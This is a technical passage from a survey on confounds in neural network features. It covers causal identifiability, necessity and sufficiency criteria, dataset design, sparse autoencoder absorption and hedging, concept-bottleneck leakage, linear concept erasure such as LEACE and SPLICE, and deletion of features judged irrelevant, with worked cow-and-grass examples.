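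These theorems depend on strong assumptions. The number of hidden variables must be known, f must be smooth and invertible, and influences along different causal paths must not cancel exactly. The variables must also have a joint density, so none can be an exact copy of another, as the background is of the animal in the first dataset. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) drops the assumption about cancelling influences if data without interventions are available, but still requires two interventions per variable. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) recovers only the causal graph of the hidden variables, but needs at most one intervention per variable and doesn't require knowing how many variables there are. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists further results based on observations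 before and after an intervention, or on sequences over time.

Intervening on hundreds of properties one at a time would take hundreds of environments. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) show in *Beyond identifiability* that the number of environments can grow with the logarithm of the number of variables if each environment changes several variables at once. For any two variables, one environment must change the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. With eleven variables, six environments meet this condition if each variable changes in a different set of three, since there are 20 such sets and none contains another. Changing one variable at a time would take eleven environments. Both designs also need an environment without interventions.

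Their result is for linear models, in which every observed quantity is a weighted sum of the hidden variables. It also requires data from two settings, with the amount of noise changing by a different ratio for each variable. Lee and colleagues describe the linear case as a first step. It does not cover images, because pixels are not weighted sums of "cow" and "grass".

With enough environments of the right kind, researchers don't have to identify a confound in advance, but the confound still has to vary separately from the concept.

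### Necessary and sufficient causes of the label

Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, try to find non-spurious features from a single dataset. They define such features by what would happen to the label if somebody changed the picture. Let Z be 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and let Y be 1 when an annotator labels the picture "cow". Y(Z=1) is the label that the picture would have if the feature were present. Their definitions, which come from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, are then

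PS = P(Y(Z=1) = 1 | Z = 0, Y = 0),

PN = P(Y(Z=0) = 0 | Z = 1, Y = 1),

PNS = P(Y(Z=1) = 1 and Y(Z=0) = 0).

PS, the probability of sufficiency, is the chance that adding the feature to a picture without it would turn a negative label into a positive one. Wang and Jordan use PS to measure how non-spurious a feature is. PN, the probability of necessity, is the chance that removing the feature would turn a positive label into a negative one, and it is low for redundant features. PNS combines the two:

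PNS = P(Z=1, Y=1)·PN + P(Z=0, Y=0)·PS.

A competent annotator would not call a camel a cow if grass were put under it, and would still call a cow a cow if the grass were taken away. On each of our datasets, grass therefore scores 0 on all three measures and cow shape scores 1. The criterion separates the two properties even on the first dataset, where no statistic can, because it uses the labels annotators would give to pictures that nobody has taken.

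Dretske uses similar counterfactuals, but he asks whether the signal would have occurred without the cow, while Wang and Jordan ask whether the label would have been different without the feature. If annotators mistake plywood cows for real ones, a cow-like shape is sufficient to cause the label "cow" but isn't a reliable sign of a cow.

To estimate PNS, Wang and Jordan use a lower bound:

PNS ≥ P(Y=1 | do(Z=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(Z=0)).

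Here, do(Z=1) means that someone makes the feature present rather than finding it there. Without such an intervention, one can sometimes estimate the difference by comparing pictures with and without the feature that are alike in other relevant respects. In the second dataset, cows get the label "cow" whether they stand on grass or sand, and camels never get it, so the difference for grass is 0 and the difference for cow shape, with the background held fixed, is 1. The first dataset allows neither comparison because it has no cows on sand and no camels on grass.

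For real images, the estimate requires several assumptions:

- The annotator's label depends only on the image.
- One can work out from each image the hidden common cause C that makes its pixels correlate.
- Given C, all values of the pixels that the feature uses remain possible.
- The data can include every combination of values of those pixels, which in practice restricts the feature to a few pixels that aren't redundant.

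Wang and Jordan fit a statistical model to the images to estimate C, then look for features that affect the label when C is held fixed. They acknowledge that if a spurious and a non-spurious feature are perfectly correlated, their method finds neither, because C determines both. This agrees with the basic argument, and finding no feature is better than presenting a grass feature as a cow feature. But the method can also miss good features. If a texture that determines the label also causes many pixels to correlate, the model may absorb it into C.

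### The price of breaking confounds by design

A researcher who can choose the pictures doesn't need to infer what would happen without the confound. Suppose she lists ten possible confounds for "cow", each with two values, such as grass or sand, or day or night. Covering every combination of these and whether the animal is a cow takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 kinds of picture, or 102,400 pictures if she wants 50 of each kind. Each further confound doubles the number.

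If she only wants no two properties to be correlated, 12 kinds are enough. She can start with a row of eleven signs, one for each property:

+ + − + + + − − − + −

She shifts the signs one place at a time, moving the last sign to the front, which gives eleven different rows, and then adds a twelfth row of all minuses. Each row describes one kind of picture. For any two properties, each of the four combinations of signs then occurs in exactly three rows. She needs at least 12 kinds of picture, because n kinds allow at most n − 1 properties that are all uncorrelated with one another.

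The saving has a cost, which is easier to see with three properties and four kinds of picture.

| Animal | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | Grass | Day |
| Cow | Sand | Night |
| Camel | Grass | Night |
| Camel | Sand | Day |

If all four kinds are equally common, no two properties are correlated. But the animal is a cow exactly when the picture shows grass by day or sand by night. A unit that responds to this combination of background and light matches the label perfectly without responding to the animal.

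The design with 12 kinds has the same weakness. No two of its rows agree on all ten confounds, so the confounds together determine the animal, and a network with several layers could learn the rule that maps them to it. A linear probe whose only inputs are one unit for each confound could not learn this rule. No confound is correlated with the label, so the weights that minimise the probe's cross-entropy loss are all zero.

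She can remove these combinations without making all 2,048 kinds of picture by photographing each scene twice, once with a cow and once with a camel. No combination of the ten confounds then carries any information about the animal. Twelve scenes are enough to keep the confounds uncorrelated with one another as well, so she needs 24 kinds of picture. But the ten confounds allow 1,024 scenes, and a unit that works in the twelve she photographed might fail in one of the other 1,012, which full crossing would also test.

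### Free of which confounds?

Even 2,048 kinds of picture cover only the confounds on the list. If all the animals in them are real, for instance, "cow" is still confounded with "cow or plywood cow". For any finite dataset, we can also define a property that matches "cow" on every picture in the dataset and differs from it on every other picture. This property is contrived, but the basic argument applies to it just as it does to grass. A researcher therefore can't use a finite dataset to show that a feature is free of every possible confound, only that it is free of certain confounds under certain conditions.

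Wang and Jordan's criterion is relative in a similar way. Their example is a feature that detects a dog's face. If most pictures without a dog's face show dogs looking away from the camera, annotators still label them "dog", so the face is not a necessary cause of the label. The face is a necessary cause if none of the pictures without one shows a dog. The feature's score therefore depends on which pictures without a face the population contains.

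Dretske's theory has the same structure, since a signal has to exclude only the relevant alternatives. "Free of confounds" is like "empty" in his refrigerator example. Once we settle which things count, whether any of them is present is a matter of fact.

A list of confounds may omit relevant alternatives, because it contains only what researchers have thought of, and for Dretske an alternative can be relevant even if nobody has mentioned it. If a district is full of plywood cows and the list omits them, a unit may pass every test on the list and still fail to carry the information that there is a cow.

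Even when the list of confounds is complete, a feature can be free of confounds without carrying information in Dretske's sense, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a unit fires for every cow and, because of random noise, for 5% of camels, whatever the background. No confound causes its errors, but its firing never makes it certain that a cow is present. Conversely, if only cows could stand on grass, the grass unit would carry the information that there is a cow.

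## How close do current methods come to features free of confounds?

Researchers studying a trained network can rarely photograph every scene twice, once with a cow and once with a camel. They usually have the network's activations, some labels and perhaps a suspicion about the confound. Sparse autoencoders use only the activations. Concept bottleneck models use labels for a list of concepts, concept erasure uses labels for the confound, and feature editing relies on a person's judgement about which features look irrelevant.

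### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. In its simplest form, it turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers f and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f has its own direction in activation space, which is a column of W_dec. Training minimises

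‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_j|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, so that only a few entries are active on any input. Some versions instead keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero. Researchers hope that each entry will correspond to one concept, including concepts nobody has labels for.

The penalty can also merge concepts. Suppose the activation vector consists of our grass unit and cow-shape unit, so it is (1, 1) for a cow on grass and (0, 0) for a camel on sand. We fix each direction's length at 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using long directions and tiny entries. With separate entries for grass and cow shape, a cow on grass has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry whose direction is halfway between the grass and cow-shape directions rebuilds the same vector with a penalty of √2 (about 1.41). The merged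 entry therefore has the lower penalty on the first dataset, where every cow is on grass.

Exceptions such as camels on grass don't necessarily make an autoencoder learn separate features for animal and background. On the second dataset, an autoencoder with two entries can rebuild every picture only if it separates grass from cow shape, which gives a total penalty of 1,000. Adding a third entry for "cow on grass" lowers the total to about 722, but the "grass" entry then fires only for the 25 camels on grass and not for the 475 cows on grass. Even on the third dataset, where animal and background are independent, the extra entry lowers the total from 1,000 to about 854.

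Researchers have found a similar pattern, called feature absorption, in language models. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of an entry that seems to track American cities but doesn't fire for New York or Detroit, which have their own entries. *AbsTopK* (2025) attributes absorption to cases where one concept always implies another, so that merging them reduces the number of active entries.

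Chanin and colleagues describe another problem, feature hedging, which occurs when the autoencoder has too few entries. If we allow only one entry on the second dataset and ignore the penalty and constant terms, an entry for cow shape alone leaves a total squared error of 500, while the merged direction leaves 25. Under squared error, it is better to rebuild two correlated features roughly than one perfectly.

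In toy experiments, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with one entry on data with two features. When the features were independent, the entry learned a clean direction for the more frequent one. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the entry mixed them, even with a stronger penalty. When the features tended not to occur together, the entry included a negative amount of the second. A strong penalty prevented mixing only when the features were positively correlated but could each occur alone.

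Researchers measured hedging in real models by adding 64 entries to trained autoencoders, continuing training, and checking how far the old directions shifted along the new ones. If the old entries had been free of hedging, they should not have shifted this way. In tests on Gemma-2-2B with autoencoders of 128 to 65,536 entries, hedging was much lower in the wider ones but never reached zero. Absorption gets worse as an autoencoder gets wider, so changing the width reduces one problem but worsens the other.

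### Separating known concepts and steering them

An autoencoder is hard to judge on ordinary text because nobody knows which concepts its entries ought to match. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, therefore wrote a grammar that generates sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is about science and has a positive sentiment. They correlated sentiment with subject area by sampling positive sentences more often among those about science, and raised the correlation in steps from 0 to 1. They then tested all the features on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated.

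They trained linear probes and several kinds of autoencoder on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and measured the feature's correlation with the concept on the test set. Probes scored highest up to a training correlation of 0.9, the correlation between cows and grass in our second dataset, but their scores stayed steady up to 0.5 and then declined.

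One type of autoencoder learned from the differences between pairs of activations, and its average score across four concepts stayed steady even when two of them had a correlation of 1. That average might not reveal a failure on the two correlated concepts, so the finding may not contradict the impossibility results, though it seems to.

Most autoencoder features were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe generally needed about ten features to reach its full accuracy. So a researcher who finds a feature that responds only to positive sentiment may have found a small part of what the network encodes about sentiment.

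Mueller and colleagues then steered the models. They set the best feature for a concept to five times its highest value in training and used probes on the last layer to see which concepts changed. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on the other concepts. (This is a third use of "selectivity", different from its use for control tasks and for single neurons.)

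| Autoencoder | Training correlation | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Keeps the k largest entries | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Keeps the k largest entries | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Trained on differences | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

A score of 0.3 means that the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. But the four concepts have eleven values in total, such as "past tense" or "fantasy", and the sum covers the seven to nine that belong to the other concepts. The average side effect is therefore roughly 40% as large as the intended effect, which is still a lot for a feature that seemed to be about one thing.

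The side effects were similar whether the training correlation was 0.1 or 0.9, so confounds in the autoencoders' training data can't explain most of them. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the features didn't interfere with one another either. Each feature apparently influences several concepts by itself after later layers process it.

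Setting a feature to five times its maximum produces activations that never occur in normal use, which may explain some of the side effects. The experiment also used simple sentences. Still, it shows that a feature can correlate with just one concept and fail Harding's control condition, which requires an intervention to leave other properties unchanged.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

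Instead of looking for concepts in a finished network, one can build a network that has to use them. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of labelled concepts from the input, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A doctor could read the predicted concepts and correct any that were wrong. In the usual joint training, the loss is

λ × (loss on the concepts) + (loss on the answer).

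Concept-based models usually predict each concept as a number between 0 and 1, and that number can carry information about more than the concept. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use cancer as an example. A tumour's grade describes how aggressive it looks under the microscope, and its stage describes how far the cancer has spread. The two are correlated but have separate definitions, and doctors need both. If the model's value for grade also contains information about stage, the concept has leaked.

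Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the predicted concepts ĉ with the true ones c. For leakage between concepts i and j, the score is

ICL = max(0, I(ĉ_i;ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i;c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

The subtraction allows for the correlation that really exists between the concepts. A second score does the same for the answer y:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ_i;y) − I(c_i;y)] / H(y)).

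Suppose that half the tumours are high-grade, half are late-stage, and grade and stage agree in 80% of patients. True grade and stage then share about 0.28 bits of information. Suppose also that the model predicts stage perfectly. Its value for grade is 0.9 for a high-grade tumour if it is late-stage and 0.8 if it is early-stage, and for a low-grade tumour it is 0.2 if late-stage and 0.1 if early-stage. With a threshold at 0.5, the model gets every grade right. But the exact value also reveals the stage, and the leakage score is about 0.48.

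Accuracy can't detect this leakage, as Parisini and colleagues confirmed on three synthetic datasets, one of tables and two of simple images. On one of the image datasets, two models predicted every concept and answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model's accuracy didn't change, but the second's dropped by 67 percentage points. The second model had been using information in its concept values that the concepts don't contain. Across the datasets, the correlation between the leakage score for the answer and this kind of drop ranged from 0.54 to 0.84.

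Leakage increased when training put little weight on the concepts. It also usually increased when the concepts were insufficient to determine the answer, or when the final part of the model was too simple to compute the answer from them. Models that represent each concept by a whole vector leaked at every setting the researchers tried. In these models, putting more weight on the concepts even increased the leakage between concepts.

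A simple remedy for leakage is to train the two parts separately and round each predicted concept to 0 or 1. Models trained this way had leakage scores close to zero, and their accuracy was about the same unless the final part was too simple for the task. In one such case, accuracy was 85% instead of nearly 100%.

But rounding doesn't remove a confound from the concept itself. If a bottleneck model trained on our first dataset used the grass unit as its "cow" concept, the predicted and true concepts would be identical on every picture, so both leakage scores would be zero. The scores compare a predicted concept with the answer and the other listed concepts, which include "grass" only if someone has added it.

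### Erasing a named confound

When researchers do suspect a particular confound, they can try to remove it from the activations. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative null space projection, which does this one probe at a time, in 2020. In 2022 they proposed a method, RLACE, that learns the whole projection at once. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues found an exact formula, known as LEACE. For a confound with a single numerical label z, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives it as

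r(x) = x − σσᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ).

Here, μ is the average activation vector, Σ contains the covariances between the activations, and σ contains the covariance of each activation with z. After this change, no activation covaries with the confound, so a linear probe can't predict it with lower squared error than always guessing its average. LEACE changes the activations least among the methods of this form that remove this covariance.

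On the second dataset, with the background as the confound, the grass unit's value becomes 0.5 for every picture. The cow-shape unit's value also changes, because it was correlated with the background.

| Picture | Number of pictures | Cow-shape value before | Cow-shape value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 1 | 1.45 |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 0 | −0.45 |
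| Camel on sand | 475 | 0 | 0.45 |

The unit's average is now 0.5 both for pictures with grass and for pictures with sand, so a probe for grass trained on cross-entropy would give it a weight of zero. The unit still separates the animals, since every cow is above 0.5 and every camel is below it. But most cows and most camels are now only 0.1 apart instead of 1, so a little noise would make them hard to tell apart.

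The activations still carry information about the background. The four values are all different, so a non-linear probe can recover it perfectly. Even the simple rule "above 0.5 means grass" is right for 95% of the pictures, because it identifies the cows and most cows stand on grass. As long as the activations show which animal is present, they also allow a good guess at the background.

On the first dataset, erasure leaves both units at 0.5 for every picture, so removing grass also removes the cow. On the third dataset, it leaves the cow-shape unit unchanged. Erasure therefore works well only if the data contain enough exceptions to the correlation between the concept and the confound, and it also needs labels for the confound.

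Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose SPLICE, which removes all covariance between the activations and the confound but preserves the activations' covariance with the task label. They also prove that preserving this covariance makes no difference if one then retrains a linear classifier without any penalty on its weights, because every method that removes the same directions leads to the same predictions. The choice of method matters when the rest of the network is left unchanged.

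They tested this on three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using sentences that begin with a profession, such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had one score for how strongly stereotypes connect it with men, and another for the gender the word itself implies, as in "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows how much a one-point rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word. A value of 1 means no effect.

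| Model | Stereotype, original | After LEACE | After SPLICE | Word's own gender, original | After LEACE | After SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

LEACE and SPLICE both nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes, and slightly reversed it. LEACE also weakened the legitimate effect of the word's own gender. SPLICE kept more of that effect, but in two of the models made it about 1.6 times as strong as before. So a method can preserve a covariance and still change how the model behaves. Holsteg and colleagues applied the methods to the last layer, and report that SPLICE sometimes fails in the middle layers.

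Later layers may rebuild a confound that researchers erase earlier in the network. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* reports erasing the direction for an object's spatial extent. One attention step later, a linear probe could read the spatial extent almost as well as before, so the information must have survived in some other form. The erasure also made the object's redshift harder to read, by considerably more than a control erasure did.

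Tests on other models had mixed results. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) removed a signal for whether an answer was correct from five language models with up to 7 billion parameters. RLACE brought linear probes down to chance in all five, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.51. After 32 rounds of null space projection, the AUROCs were still between 0.58 and 0.75. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that LEACE could remove nearly all the linearly readable information about syntax while only slightly reducing how well a classifier translated single words. Removing a confound seems to do little damage when it is mostly unrelated to the task.

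Erasure can be useful even if it is incomplete. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) removed information about a text's language from the vectors that search systems use to compare documents. The systems then became better at matching summaries of the same Swiss court case in different languages, except for one system whose matching was already perfect. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that reduced even non-linear probes for gender to nearly random guessing on one set of word vectors. It does this by keeping fewer dimensions, and the fewer it keeps, the more other information it is likely to lose.

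### Deleting features that look irrelevant

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a method, SHIFT, that needs no labels for the confound. Its test case resembles our first dataset. The researchers trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested it on a balanced set that also contained female professors and male nurses.

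The classifier read the activations of Pythia-70M. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers, and looked at the passages of ordinary text that activated each one. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession, for example because a feature promoted words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero.

| Classifier | Profession, accuracy | Gender, accuracy | Profession in the worst group |
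|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After deleting the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After deletion and retraining on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Deleting 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, and 50% would mean no connection. After deletion and retraining, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although its training data had no labeled examples of female professors or male nurses. Deleting neurons worked much less well, and the researchers could hardly interpret them.

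This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the method uses more than inputs and labels. Gender and profession vary separately in the ordinary text, which makes the features distinguishable, and the researchers supplied the knowledge that gender is irrelevant. They had also designed the dataset around gender and knew what to look for, so the experiment doesn't show that people would recognise a confound they didn't expect, such as the sky that the corner detectors may have responded to.

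It also depends on how reliable such judgements are. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists and a language model independently assessed 723 candidate features. The psychologists accepted 138 and the model accepted 286, with 103 accepted by both. The psychologists had therefore rejected almost two thirds of the model's choices. In *Less is Enough* (2026), human annotators confirmed about 85% of the features that a different language model had selected as relevant to toxicity or to rating answers. That study didn't check the features the model had rejected, so it can't show how many relevant ones the model missed.

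Later work mostly replaced the human with labels for the confound. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) deletes features whose average activation is higher on pictures with the confound than on pictures without it by more than some threshold. This risks deleting features for the concept too when the concept and the confound are correlated in the data. On our second dataset, average activation differs between pictures with and without grass by 1 for the grass unit and 0.9 for the cow-shape unit, so any threshold below 0.9 deletes both. On the third dataset, the difference for the cow-shape unit is 0.

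*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, scores such deletions by how much of the possible improvement they achieve:

S = (accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

For the 55 features above, this gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) applied a version of the test to Gemma-2-2B, with a language model as the judge. Scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81. The judge probably added little because the features had already been selected using labels for the confound.

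The automated test now looks unreliable as a measure of autoencoder quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) followed four autoencoders through training. Two of them scored worse as training went on, even at the test's standard setting of ten deleted features, and with 500 deleted features, scores generally declined. Chanin also trained autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known, and found that the score could be negatively correlated with how well an autoencoder had recovered those features. A high score on this test is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has isolated a confound, though these findings don't undermine the original result, which measured the classifier's accuracy directly.

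Better autoencoders may still help. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment on biographies with autoencoders specialised for the subject, and accuracy in the worst group rose from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining. But it used balanced labels instead of human judgement to choose the features, so part of the gain may come from the labels.

### What each method needs to know

The table includes two methods from earlier sections, probes trained on outlined objects and truth probes trained on answers that break the rules.

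| Method | Must somebody name the confound? | Does it need decorrelated data? | Largest models with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder alone | No | Not to train, but exceptions help to separate concepts | Gemma-2-2B, where features still mixed concepts or had side effects |
| Concept bottleneck with rounded concepts | Only to check for leakage from it | Yes, to keep a confound out of the concept itself | Small networks on synthetic data |
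| Linear erasure | Yes | Yes, or it removes the concept too | Llama 2 13B |
| Deleting features by human judgement | No, but somebody has to recognise it | No labelled data, but the text used for inspection must vary | Pythia-70M |
| Deleting features by labels | Yes | Yes, to spare features for the concept | Gemma-2-2B |
| Probe trained on outlined objects | No, if it lies outside the object | No, but it needs the outlines | ResNet50 |
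| Truth probe trained on rule-breaking answers | Yes | Yes | Llama 3.3 70B |

The best-supported results in this table are for named confounds. In the biographies, for example, the balanced set shows that the edited classifier no longer relies much on gender, but it can't establish that the classifier recognises professions. Nurses' biographies probably mention hospitals more often than professors' do, so a classifier that relied on the word "hospital" could score highly on all four groups and still fail on a professor of surgery. To detect this, someone would have to think of hospitals as a possible confound and collect biographies of professors who work in them.

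Removing one confound can increase a classifier's reliance on another. Suppose all the cows in the first dataset are also photographed by day and all the camels by night, and a classifier uses grass and daylight equally. If researchers delete its grass feature and retrain it on the same pictures, it can come to rely entirely on daylight. It would then correctly label cows photographed on sand by day, so a test on those pictures would make the removal look completely successful. Retraining in SHIFT carries this risk whenever the people inspecting the features miss a confound, and accuracy on the original data can't reveal the problem.
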